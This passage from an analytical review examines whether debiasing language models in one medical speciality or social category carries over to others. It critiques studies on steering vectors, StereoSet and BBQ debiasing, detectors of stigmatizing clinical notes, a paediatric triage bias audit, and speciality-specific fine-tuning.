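Fine-tuning can do more than shift every speciality's score by the same amount. A model can distinguish chest pain from psychosis, so it can learn to change its answers differently for each. With enough good training examples from both fields, fine-tuning can raise the cardiology score while lowering the psychiatry score. The observed speciality scores also did not all shift by the same amount.

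Extending the calculation slightly shows when harm is likely. Suppose each field's correction is the sum of a shared part and a separate part for that field, and both start at zero and are trained in small steps at the same learning rate. Every case trains the shared part, but only a seventh of the cases train any one separate part. The average bias therefore shrinks eight times as fast as each field's departure from the average. The bias in cardiology first worsens from −1.24 to about −1.27, and in neurosurgery from −0.76 to about −0.83, before both move towards zero. The harm is small and temporary if training continues for long enough. But if a field has no training cases, its separate part stays at zero, so the field keeps the shared shift.

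Real networks are far more complicated, but researchers have found something like a shared shift inside some of them. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with adapters on several artificial tasks, such as always choosing the riskier of two options. What the adapter added to the model's internal numbers at different words nearly always lay along a single direction, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained a steering vector, a single list of numbers to add in place of the adapter, and it worked at least as well on most of the tasks.

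The same change inside a model can affect its answers differently depending on the prompt. In another task, the model had to choose risky options only if the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers added the same vector whether or not the trigger was there, and the model still followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The model's later layers combine the vector with the rest of the text, and preliminary tests suggested that the vector changed how strongly the model responded to the trigger. The words "chest pain" could play a similar role in a medical case.

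Adapters can also do more than a single vector. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compared the two on mathematics problems. "Bias" in the title means a constant added inside a network, not a prejudice. Single vectors came close to full fine-tuning for nearly all the models, and adapters closed the remaining gap in most cases. Neither study tried to reduce social bias, so they show only that a pooled correction could treat fields differently. Whether it does depends on the training cases.

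### Correcting one social category at a time

The broadest test of whether correcting one bias affects others covers social categories rather than medical fields. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten open models with one to seven billion weights, targeting bias about gender, race, religion and professions in turn. They tested each of the 160 resulting interventions on all four categories, for 640 evaluations.

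Two of the techniques, logit steering and activation patching, look for a direction inside the model that corresponds to the bias, much as BiasScore does in a text encoder, and subtract it while the model runs. Logit steering does this in one layer, and activation patching does it in the last five. The third technique instructs the model to avoid stereotypes and gives it examples. The fourth, BiasEdit, trains small helper networks to change some of the weights in one layer.

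The test items came from *StereoSet* (2020), a crowdsourced benchmark of stereotypes. Each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, the stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotyped one is that he is a college-educated teacher, and the irrelevant one is about dogs' tails. The researchers calculated three scores from the probabilities that a model gave to the continuations:

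- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items in which the stereotyped continuation is more probable than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50.
- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which at least one of these two is more probable than the irrelevant one. The ideal is 100.
- The ICAT score (short for Idealized Context Association Test) combines them as LMS × (the smaller of SS and 100 − SS) ÷ 50. The ideal is again 100.

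A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72. If a correction lowers the SS to 55 but also lowers the LMS to 78, the ICAT worsens to 78 × 45 ÷ 50 = 70.2, even though the preference for stereotypes has halved.

Chand and colleagues found that ICAT scores improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of interventions but worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations of other categories. They concluded that every debiasing intervention involves trade-offs.

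These percentages don't show whether spillover was harmful on balance, because they leave out the share of off-target evaluations that improved significantly. If 30% had improved, improvements would have been nearly as common as declines. Because ICAT includes the language modelling score, some of the 31.5% may also reflect models that became less coherent without becoming more stereotyped.

The average results suggest general damage of this kind. The ICAT score for professions fell by 3.16 points when the correction targeted bias about professions. When it targeted racial bias, the score fell by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for professions. If a correction lowers the score for its own target about as much as for other categories, its effects on those categories are weak evidence that reducing one bias increases another.

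Most of the techniques also did not reliably reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered its target's stereotype score in 72.5% of its 40 runs, compared with 45% for the prompt, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. Random changes would lower the score about half the time. The researchers report a dense cluster of runs in which stereotyping fell for the target and rose elsewhere, but random changes would produce this pattern in roughly a quarter of all runs.

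Sample size is again a problem, at least for religion. The benchmark has 976 items on race but only 78 on religion. If a model with an LMS of 90 changes its preference on one religion item, its ICAT for religion moves by about 2.3 points, compared with 0.2 for one race item. Religion had both the largest helpful spillovers and the largest harmful ones, as one would expect from a small, noisy sample. Chand and colleagues also mention this possibility.

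Critics cited in the paper have found spelling and grammar errors in the benchmark, as well as items that may not express a harmful stereotype at all. The models are also small by current standards, and the smaller ones generally lost the most coherence. None of the four techniques was ordinary fine-tuning. BiasEdit comes closest because it changes weights, but only in one layer.

### Do overlapping representations explain spillover?

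Chand and colleagues think spillover happens because a model's representations of gender, race and religion overlap. They attribute this overlap to training texts that constantly mention the three together. Western writing about religion, for example, often also discusses gender roles, ethnic identity and particular jobs. An intervention that changes how the model represents gender would therefore also alter how it represents religion.

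Geometry makes this idea precise, at least for the two techniques that subtract a direction. Let the model's internal state be an arrow, with one direction for gender and another for religion. Their overlap is the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is zero at right angles. Removing the gender component has this effect:

new religion component = old religion component − overlap × gender component

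If the gender component is 2 and the overlap is 0.5, the correction subtracts 1 from the religion component. A religion component of 1 would fall to zero, so the correction would remove both biases. A religion component of 0.3 would become −0.7, more than twice as far from zero as before. Overlap can therefore explain spillover, but not why spillover should usually be harmful.

Chand and colleagues had already calculated a direction for each category, so they could have checked whether categories whose directions overlap more also showed more spillover. They report no such comparison, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

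Later work has measured overlap more directly. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, that contribute to bias. They gave three models sentences with a missing word, such as a claim that either "women" or "men" are too sensitive. They raised each neuron's activity in steps from zero to its normal level and estimated how much this widened the gap between the probabilities of the two words. For each of seven kinds of bias, they selected the 500 neurons with the strongest effect.

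The sets of neurons that Gamboa and colleagues found for different biases overlapped, and those for gender, nationality and social class shared the most neurons with the others. When the researchers switched off these neurons, bias scores on a separate test fell by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 26% in Olmo 3 7B and 22% in Gemma 3 4B. This supports the idea that models use some of the same mechanisms for different biases. But the researchers selected neurons that increase bias, so a neuron in two sets tends to increase both biases, and switching it off to correct one should also reduce the other.

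Other experiments have found this. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) corrected three small models for gender and race only, and their scores also improved for social class, nationality, religion and physical appearance. But the overall score of the smallest model, TinyBERT, overshot neutral, going from 58.16 to 46.22 on a scale where 50 is neutral. It ended closer to neutral than it began, but on the other side, which a strong shared shift might explain.

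*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct counterexample because its tests included the same type of StereoSet item that Chand and colleagues used. Its method strengthens neurons instead of suppressing them. Pan, Raj and colleagues asked models simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. They then found the neurons that contributed most to the right answers and amplified them whenever the model ran. Amplifying neurons identified with questions about one social category also reduced bias in others. Individual scores sometimes got worse, but the models kept most of their reasoning ability, whereas several rival methods, including BiasEdit, caused substantial losses. The general damage in the earlier study may therefore have come from the techniques it used and may not be an unavoidable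 effect of debiasing.

The same internal representation can also be harmless in one task and harmful in another. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) examined how models represent race and ethnicity and found the information spread over many internal units. Bias arose when a model used this information in a task where race was irrelevant. This may matter more in medicine than the overlap between gender and religion. A model may use a patient's sex sensibly when estimating aneurysm risk but wrongly when choosing a painkiller. Weakening the representation everywhere would fix the painkiller choice but make the risk estimate worse.

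### Spillover from fine-tuning

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (February 2026), Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das tested spillover from fine-tuning itself. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They trained adapters for three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on 3,847 questions about gender, then tested the adapted models on gender and nine other categories.

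The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark in which half the questions lack the information needed to answer them. In one example, parents must choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good teacher. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other version of the question adds the teachers' experience and reviews, which make one teacher the correct answer.

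When answerable and unanswerable questions were combined, accuracy rose significantly in all nine untargeted categories in every model. The average gains were 14.52% for Mistral, 7.56% for Llama and 3.69% for Qwen. But on the unanswerable questions alone, accuracy about physical appearance fell in all three models (p < 0.001), and in Llama it also fell for sexual orientation and disability. The combined results didn't show these losses because the gains on the answerable questions were larger.

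This is better evidence of harmful spillover than the 31.5% figure. Accuracy in one category fell in three models from different developers, and that category has 788 unanswerable questions, about ten times as many items as religion has in StereoSet. These questions are not all independent, since one scenario can supply several. Part of Mistral's improvement came from learning to reply in the required format, but that can't explain a fall in accuracy.

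The training may have made the models more likely to name someone. Half of the gender questions had a definite answer, and accuracy on answerable questions rose by 26.40% in Mistral and 11.43% in Llama. A greater tendency to name someone would raise accuracy on those questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because average accuracy on unanswerable questions also rose, by about 3% in each model.

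Paraschou and colleagues did not train a comparison model on questions unrelated to gender, so the decline could come from training on this type of question rather than from gender debiasing. They also measured accuracy but not whether the mistakes matched stereotypes. When a model wrongly names someone, its answer may follow a stereotype or contradict one, so lower accuracy does not always mean more bias.

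Harmful spillover is well documented in older kinds of machine learning. Paraschou and colleagues cite a comparison of methods that improve fairness for one characteristic, in which fairness for others fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average. They also cite a study of healthcare prediction models in which correcting for one characteristic could increase disparities in others, while correcting for several at once gave more balanced results. Correcting for several does not always work. When Benkirane and colleagues balanced their training cases by both gender and ethnicity, the largest ethnic gap in accuracy still grew slightly.

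### From social categories to specialities

These experiments all measure how correcting bias in one social category affects bias in another. A corresponding test for medical specialities would correct a model's sex bias using only cardiology cases, then measure its sex bias in psychiatry. None of the experiments included such a test, so their results apply to specialities only by analogy.

Correcting sex bias in either cardiology or psychiatry would probably affect the other field more strongly than a gender correction affects religious bias, because the patient's sex is the same idea in both fields, whereas gender and religion are different ideas that models have learned to associate. If a model is biased against women in both fields, training on cardiology cases could also help psychiatric patients. If it is biased against women in cardiology but against men in psychiatry, the same correction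 could increase the bias in psychiatry unless the training cases also showed the model how the two fields differ.

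## Finding stigmatizing language in obstetric notes and in general hospital notes

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) ran the closest available test of whether training in one speciality carries over to others. They used detectors, which label biased language in clinical notes but don't diagnose patients or write notes. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, they trained detectors on obstetric notes and tested them on general hospital notes, then did the reverse. They concluded that "specialty-specific fine-tuning is essential" for this task.

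Their detectors classify short passages as stigmatizing if they judge or devalue the patient, privileging if they describe the patient positively, and neutral otherwise. Each label describes the tone of one passage about one patient, so to show that a hospital treats groups differently, researchers have to compare how often the labels occur in each group. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, ran a detector on 13 million notes from one US health system and found language that cast doubt on the patient's credibility in 0.82% of them. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, department and other factors, the odds of such language were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients.

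### Uses in debiasing

Developers could use a detector to filter clinical notes before training a model on them, or to check notes that a model has drafted. Stigmatizing language can also affect a model that only reads it. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral cases about four conditions, including sickle cell disease and fibromyalgia, then changed the wording but not the clinical facts. For example, they changed a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" to one who "is insisting" on it. Across nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single stigmatizing sentence shifted decisions towards less intensive care. Asking a model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding helped less than letting it reason for longer, which is one reason to use a separate detector.

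The simplest detector searches for a list of words, but it also flags harmless uses of them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 sections of AI-drafted outpatient notes for 251 terms. They found at least one term in 21.4% of the drafts and in 24.0% of the versions that clinicians had edited. But the word "control" accounted for 35% of matches in the drafts, and many of these were probably about blood pressure or diabetes. "Failure" was also among the most common matches, and it appears in the term "heart failure".

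### 1,290 passages from two hospitals

Landi and colleagues also started from a word list, but they used it only to find passages worth labelling. They took 62 terms from earlier research, asked four people with clinical training to rate them, and kept the 55 with the clearest positive or negative associations. They then extracted the text around these words from two collections of notes:

| | Obstetric passages | General passages |
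|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Mount Sinai, New York | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston (the public MIMIC-IV data set) |
| Type of note | Notes by doctors about births | Discharge summaries from hospital wards and the emergency department |
| Number of passages | 1,015 | 275 |
| Selection | Random | Five for each of the 55 words |
| Neutral | 54% | 60% |
| Privileging | 26.9% | 12.7% |
| Stigmatizing | 18.7% | 26.9% |

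Three clinicians labelled the passages. The abstract implies that all three labelled every passage, but the methods section describes an overlap of only 100 passages, all of them obstetric. Agreement on those was high (0.86, where 1 is perfect). Most of the other passages therefore seem to have only one person's label, and nobody measured agreement on the general notes.

### How "difficult" changes meaning

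The clinicians often labelled the same word differently in the two collections. In the obstetric notes, "difficult" described a procedure, as in "a difficult extraction" of a baby, and the clinicians labelled it neutral. In the general notes, a doctor called a man with a history of alcohol abuse "a difficult historian", meaning it was hard to get a clear medical history from him, and the clinicians labelled this stigmatizing. "Angry" was always labelled stigmatizing in the obstetric passages but sometimes neutral in the general ones. "Believes" was always labelled neutral in the obstetric passages but sometimes stigmatizing in the general ones.

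These examples show why a detector trained only on births might fail elsewhere. If "difficult" is always neutral in its training data, the detector has no evidence that the word can be an insult. But the surrounding text usually shows which meaning is intended. "Difficult extraction" would be neutral in any department, and an obstetrician could also write "difficult historian". A single detector could learn both uses if its training data included both.

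Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, had already compared finding stigmatizing language to working out which sense of a word a writer intends. They found that a detector that always gave each listed word its most common label did fairly well, but language models that also used the surrounding text did considerably better.

The case for separate detectors would be stronger if the same sentence were neutral in one speciality and stigmatizing in another. Psychiatric notes could provide examples, because describing a patient as agitated or poorly groomed is part of a standard psychiatric examination but may be gratuitous in a note about a broken wrist. Landi and colleagues don't test this directly, since no passage has separate labels for different fields.

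### The scores in both directions

The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the passages given a label that really deserve it, and recall is the share of the deserving passages that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 60 passages are stigmatizing and a detector flags 50 passages, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.80 (40/50), its recall is 0.67 (40/60) and its F1 is 0.73. Landi and colleagues calculated F1 for each of the three labels and averaged the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

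The best obstetric detector used GatorTron, a fairly small language model trained on clinical text. It scored 0.96 on unseen obstetric passages and 0.66 on general ones. The best detector trained on general passages scored 0.80 on unseen general passages and 0.71 on obstetric ones.

Landi and colleagues describe these changes as drops of 44% and 11%. The 11% is correct, but the first drop, from 0.957 to 0.660, is 31% of the starting score. Dividing by the final score gives 45%, so they may have used the wrong denominator. The difference between the two directions is still substantial, but the ratio is closer to three to one than four to one.

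### Which comparison matters

The researchers take the smaller drop as evidence that training on a variety of specialities helps a detector generalise. That is reasonable, but a detector that scores low on the kind of notes it was trained on also has less room to drop. A hospital choosing a detector for its labour ward would care which one works best there, not how much each one's score dropped between settings.

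The table below shows that comparison for three versions of GatorTron. The first two complete the sentence "This sentence is" with a word such as "negative". The first also repeats the listed word to draw attention to it. The third is an ordinary classifier.

| Version | Obstetric test, obstetric training | Obstetric test, general training | General test, obstetric training | General test, general training |
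|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a sentence, word repeated | 0.957 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.719 |
| Completes a sentence, word not repeated | 0.949 | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.803 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.946 | 0.590 | 0.677 | 0.595 |

On obstetric passages, every model the researchers trained separately on each type of note did consistently and clearly better after obstetric training than after general training. The gap was smallest for Med42-8B, a medical version of Llama, which scored 0.92 after obstetric training and 0.82 after general training.

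Results on the general passages are less consistent. Training on general passages worked better in the first two versions, but the ordinary classifier did better after training on obstetric ones. The score of 0.80 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.91. If the researchers divided the general passages in the same proportions as the obstetric ones, only about 55 were left for testing. About seven of those would have been privileging, and they would have determined a third of the score.

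Landi and colleagues also seem to have chosen this detector because it had the highest test score. Researchers usually choose using a separate development set, which would have favoured the version with the repeated word. That version scored 0.94 on the development set but 0.72 on the test set, not much better than the obstetric detector's 0.66.

The obstetric detectors had about 609 training passages and the general ones about 165, again assuming the same division. Some of the obstetric detectors' advantage on obstetric passages may come from having nearly four times as many examples. On general passages, the general detectors usually did better despite having fewer examples, which is better evidence that relevant examples matter.

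### Why the general passages were harder

Part of the fall from 0.96 to 0.66 comes from the general passages being harder, not from transfer. Landi and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B without training it on either collection. Given the word to focus on, it scored 0.78 on obstetric passages and 0.60 on general ones. If the extra difficulty lowered GatorTron's score by the same 0.18, it would account for about 60% of GatorTron's 0.30-point drop.

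How the passages were selected probably contributed to this. The obstetric passages were a random sample, so common words dominated, and one word supplied 127 passages. A detector could score well on them by learning how doctors normally use a few common words. The general set had exactly five passages for each word, however rare. Thirteen of the 55 words didn't appear in the obstetric notes, and these account for 65 of the 275 general passages.

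GatorTron still labelled all the passages correctly for seven of the 13 new words. Its mistakes on the other six often involved psychiatric notes, as did many of its mistakes elsewhere. Harrigian and colleagues found a similar weakness when they moved detectors to notes from the same Boston hospital. The detectors did poorly on psychiatric patients' descriptions of their own behaviour and on passages about relatives, who often speak for patients too ill to speak for themselves. This is the best evidence in either study of a difficulty tied to one speciality. But both studies used MIMIC-IV, so the problem could partly reflect how staff at one hospital write psychiatric notes.

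### Smaller losses with broader training

Harrigian and colleagues used about 5,000 labelled passages from each of two sources, MIMIC-IV and Johns Hopkins. The Johns Hopkins notes covered internal medicine, emergency medicine, paediatrics, obstetrics and surgery. They trained detectors for three separate tasks: finding doubts about patients' credibility, descriptions of whether they follow medical advice, and positive or negative descriptions of their behaviour.

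In all six comparisons, a detector trained at the other hospital did significantly worse than one trained on local notes. F1 was 0.03 to 0.08 lower, a much smaller drop than in the obstetric study. More training data, a broader mix of specialities and different labels could all have contributed to the smaller drop, so we can't attribute it to the mix alone.

These results also show that comparing a detector only with its own home score is misleading. The Johns Hopkins detector for following medical advice scored 0.85 at home and 0.86 in Boston, but a detector trained in Boston scored 0.92 on the same Boston passages. Because the Boston passages were easier, the comparison with the home score misses a loss of 0.06.

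### Separating the speciality from the hospital

Landi and colleagues conclude that the variety of specialities matters more than the difference between hospitals. Their experiment can't establish this, because the speciality, the hospital and the type of note all changed together in both directions. A discharge summary may end with a standard message to the patient, such as "it was a pleasure taking care of you", which is unlikely to appear in a note written during a birth.

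In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) kept the speciality the same and changed the hospital. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to find stigmatizing language about substance use in intensive care notes from Boston, then tested it on intensive care notes from Wisconsin. When half of the test notes contained stigmatizing language, F1 was 0.97 in Boston and 0.98 in Wisconsin.

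This suggests that moving a detector to another hospital need not make it much worse, and makes it more plausible that the change of speciality caused some of the obstetric detector's problems. But a simple keyword search also improved, from 0.68 to 0.85, so the Wisconsin notes were probably easier. The task was also narrower, and the most common examples included stock phrases such as "alcohol abuse", which a detector can recognise at a new hospital more easily than it can classify uses of the word "difficult".

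When Sethi and colleagues used all 288,130 Wisconsin notes, only 0.72% of which were stigmatizing, F1 fell to 0.76. Only the proportion of stigmatizing notes had changed, not the detector or the hospital. In a collection like this, a detector that catches 98% of the stigmatizing notes and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 2,000 notes correctly and 2,900 wrongly. A developer who used it to filter training data would discard more harmless notes than harmful ones. Landi and colleagues selected only passages that contained a listed word, so their 0.96 doesn't show how a detector would perform on whole notes either.

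A better test would compare several specialities within one hospital, using the same type of note, selected in the same way. No such test of a detector appears to have been published. Beach and colleagues drew notes from four clinical fields in one health system, but they used a single detector and did not compare it with separate detectors for each field. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (2026) examined 93,107 notes from a large public health system and found stigmatizing language concentrated in acute notes by social workers, counsellors and psychologists. Researchers comparing departments would therefore need to account for the writer's profession, or they could mistake a difference between professions for one between specialities.

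### Whose judgement the labels represent

All these scores measure agreement with the people who labelled the passages. Landi and colleagues' labels come only from clinicians, and the researchers acknowledge that patients may read the same words differently. Some of the printed examples are also hard to reconcile. The clinicians labelled a wife's report that her husband had become argumentative as neutral, partly because the description came from someone else, yet they labelled a daughter's report that a man was unwilling to eat or get out of bed as stigmatizing.

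Other researchers have found the task more subjective than the agreement of 0.86 suggests. *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* (2026), which also used obstetric notes, reported initial agreement of only 0.4, though on a different scale, where zero means agreement no better than chance.

*Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) prompted a language model to take the patient's perspective and label each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. Notes about people with schizophrenia had a higher share of negative sentences than notes about people with other psychiatric diagnoses. This could reflect clinicians' bias, but an accurate description of severe symptoms may also be unpleasant to read. A psychiatry department would have to decide how to label such descriptions before training its own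 detector.

### One detector trained on both collections

Landi and colleagues trained each detector on either obstetric or general passages, never both. Their general detector saw no examples from Mount Sinai's obstetric notes, so its score of 0.71 there doesn't show how well a pooled detector could do. A pooled detector would normally train on some obstetric examples, and it might keep most of the specialist's accuracy while also learning to recognize descriptions of patients as difficult historians. The Johns Hopkins detectors were trained on notes pooled from five fields, including obstetrics, and scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on their own hospital's notes. Those scores are for different labels, so they can't be compared directly with the specialist's 0.96.

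A department might also need fewer local examples than the obstetric study suggests. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) used Harrigian and colleagues' Boston passages with only two labels, stigmatizing or not. The best model fine-tuned on 3,543 labelled passages scored 0.93, while a general-purpose model with 32 labelled passages in its prompt scored 0.90. Prompting did less well in the obstetric study, where the best prompted model scored 0.87 and the fine-tuned GatorTron scored 0.96. But with prompting, every department could share one model and supply its own examples.

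## Evidence that shared or ordinary training can be enough

Hospitals would have little reason to pay for speciality-specific debiasing if training a model to perform its task well also reduced its bias, or if one round of fairness training worked throughout medicine. There is some evidence for both possibilities, and the best of it comes from a children's emergency department.

### Training for accuracy in children's triage

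Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained a model to rate how urgently children needed care, from 1 (immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (no tests or treatment expected). They trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on short summaries of about 117,000 visits to one children's hospital, using the triage nurse's rating as the right answer for each visit. Nothing in the training rewarded equal treatment of patient groups.

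In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, the same team then tested ten open models for bias. Each model rated 352 real cases, first as written and then with one added phrase about the patient or the circumstances. The 39 phrases covered race, language, insurance, housing, earlier hospital visits, how crowded the department was and other details. The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stayed the same. The prompt listed nearly all of the added details as invalid reasons for a rating.

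The researchers measured each effect as a difference:

change = rating with the phrase − rating without it

Since 5 is the least urgent rating, a positive change is an undertriage shift, which could make a child wait longer, and a negative change is an overtriage shift. For example, if a model rates a feverish child 3, and then 4 when the prompt adds that the family is uninsured, the change is +1. These shifts are relative to the model's own first answer, so an undertriage shift could also correct a rating that was too urgent.

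Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 16.02% of comparisons before fine-tuning and 5.27% afterwards. Averaging over all 39 phrases in the detailed results gives higher figures, about 20% and 6%, so the headline numbers may leave some phrases out. Either way, the rate fell by about two-thirds. Changes of more than one level in response to race, language, income, insurance or housing almost disappeared.

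Larger models and medical models did not do better. OpenAI's much larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its rating in 40.75% of comparisons, and Google's medical model, MedGemma-27B-IT, did so in 41.18%. One smaller version of MedGemma was erratic, giving the same rating in all five runs for only 3.72% of unchanged cases, and the researchers left it out of the bias analysis.

### Comparing groups with each other

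Adding that a patient spoke English changed the fine-tuned model's rating slightly more often (6.25%) than adding that the patient needed an interpreter (5.40%). These are changes from the version with no added phrase, and they do not show which patients the model favours. Models can react to almost any change in a text, as Yang and colleagues found with paraphrases, and the audit did not include an irrelevant phrase as a control.

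Comparing opposite phrases is more informative. For each phrase, subtracting the share of overtriage shifts from the share of undertriage shifts gives the model's net lean towards less urgent ratings. The table, calculated from the audit's results, shows how much further the model leaned that way for the first group than for the second, in percentage points:

| Groups compared | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
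|---|---|---|
| Stable housing and unstable housing | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| High-income and low-income area | 18.2 | 3.4 |
| English speaker and patient needing an interpreter | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Commercial insurance and no insurance | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| White and Black | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The original model treated better-off children as less urgent, the opposite of the usual concern. Fine-tuning removed most of this difference for housing, income and language, but only about 40% of it for insurance. The remaining insurance gap is equivalent to about 16 of the 352 children. The gap between Black and white children was almost zero before fine-tuning and grew afterwards by the equivalent of about five children. Young and Matthews cite another triage audit that took patients' outcomes into account and also found harmful changes in priority from homelessness but not from race.

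Fine-tuning also made one effect worse, which isn't visible in the overall fall from 16.02% to 5.27%. When the added phrase described a busy night or weekend, the original model gave a less urgent rating in 7.10% of cases and a more urgent one in 8.24%. The fine-tuned model gave a less urgent rating in 10.51% and a more urgent one in 2.84%. This could be dangerous, because a busy department doesn't make a child less sick.

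### Stable answers can be wrong

A model that rated every child 2 would never change its answer, so it would get a perfect score for stability while being useless for triage. To rule this out, we need to know how accurate the models were. The audit doesn't report this, but Aljohani and colleagues had already tested the same models on essentially the same cases:

| Model | Ratings changed by a race or language phrase | Ratings that differed from the nurse's |
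|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 25.9% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B (medical) | 10.5% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT (medical) | 12.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 22.8% | 45.6% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT (medical) | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.8% | 52.6% |

MedLLaMA2-7B ranked second for stability but was by far the least accurate model in the table. In 77% of all cases, it gave a rating of 1 or 2 to a child whom the nurse had rated 3, 4 or 5. It was stable largely because it treated nearly every child as an emergency. MedGemma-27B-IT, by contrast, was the most accurate model without triage training, but it changed its rating in about 40% of comparisons.

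The fine-tuned model improved on both measures. The researchers also checked that it still responded to information that should matter. When they added that a child was having a seizure, it gave a more urgent rating in every case, compared with 85.8% of cases for the original model. For severe pain, the figure rose from 63.9% to 89.8%. But adding a list of likely tests and treatments made its rating less urgent in 5.1% of cases, although needing more resources is never a reason for a less urgent rating.

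The nurse's rating is an imperfect standard. Physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases agreed with the nurse in 74%, so the fine-tuned model differed from the nurses about as often as the physicians did. The model may also have learned the nurses' biases. The kind of mistake matters too. GPT-4o differed from the nurses in 57.0% of cases, more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model, but it gave a less urgent rating to a child whom the nurse had rated 2 in only 2.3% of all cases, compared with 6.3% for the fine-tuned model.

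*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a newer commercial model. In several settings, fine-tuned small models gave the exact rating more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Claude did best on a measure that allows slight overtriage but no undertriage.

Training for accuracy may reduce bias because it leaves fewer close calls. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.42 to a rating of 3 and 0.40 to a rating of 2. A phrase that shifts 0.03 from the 3 to the 2 would change the answer. After training, the probabilities might be 0.80 and 0.15, and the same shift would not change the answer. The model would still have the same bias, which could change its answer in another close case. The fine-tuned model's answers came from scores for all five ratings, so the researchers could have checked for this,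 but they report only the final ratings.

### Evidence for both sides

This experiment supports both sides of the debate. Aljohani and colleagues trained the model for one task in one department, using that hospital's own records, which seems to favour specialised training. But they set no fairness target and used a single adapter for the whole range of routine physical complaints, so the result could also support ordinary pooled training. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to train another copy on records from other departments or hospitals and test it on the same children. The obstetric detector study also lacked a pooled comparison.

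The audit also does not break down its results by type of complaint, so it would not show a difference like the one Young and Matthews found in *EQUITRIAGE*, where the gap between women and men in two models was much larger for chest pain than for psychiatric complaints. Aljohani and colleagues left out children who came mainly for mental health problems, because those children follow a separate triage process. They also chose well-documented cases, so the model might be less stable with the sparse notes that nurses often write.

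When the audit was repeated on 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook, described as external, the fine-tuned model kept its rating about 96% of the time. But its training data also included 245 handbook-style cases, apparently the same ones, so the result adds little evidence that the improvement would carry over to another hospital.

### Exam questions from six specialities

If each speciality needed its own training, a model trained on cardiology questions should be most accurate in cardiology. Yan, Wu and colleagues tested this in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025). They built a dataset, S-MedQA, by sorting about 24,000 medical exam questions into 15 specialities, using GPT-3.5 for the training questions and a medical expert for the test questions. They then fine-tuned eight open models on each of six specialities separately and on all six together, and tested every version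 in every speciality.

These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test questions | No fine-tuning | Trained on the same speciality | Best model trained on another speciality | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 64.0 | 69.3 | 69.9 (neurology) | 72.9 |
| Gastroenterology | 67.5 | 73.3 | 76.5 (cardiology) | 79.5 |
| Infectious diseases | 65.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 (cardiology) | 75.4 |
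| Neurology | 66.8 | 76.9 | 76.2 (cardiology) | 77.8 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 65.0 | 68.7 | 70.5 (cardiology) | 70.8 |
| Paediatrics | 64.5 | 70.2 | 71.7 (neurology) | 74.1 |

The pooled model did best in every field. Among the six models trained on a single speciality, the one trained on the field being tested did best only in neurology. (According to the paper's caption, this never happened, but the paper's own figures show that it did.) In infectious diseases, the model trained on that field scored lowest of the six.

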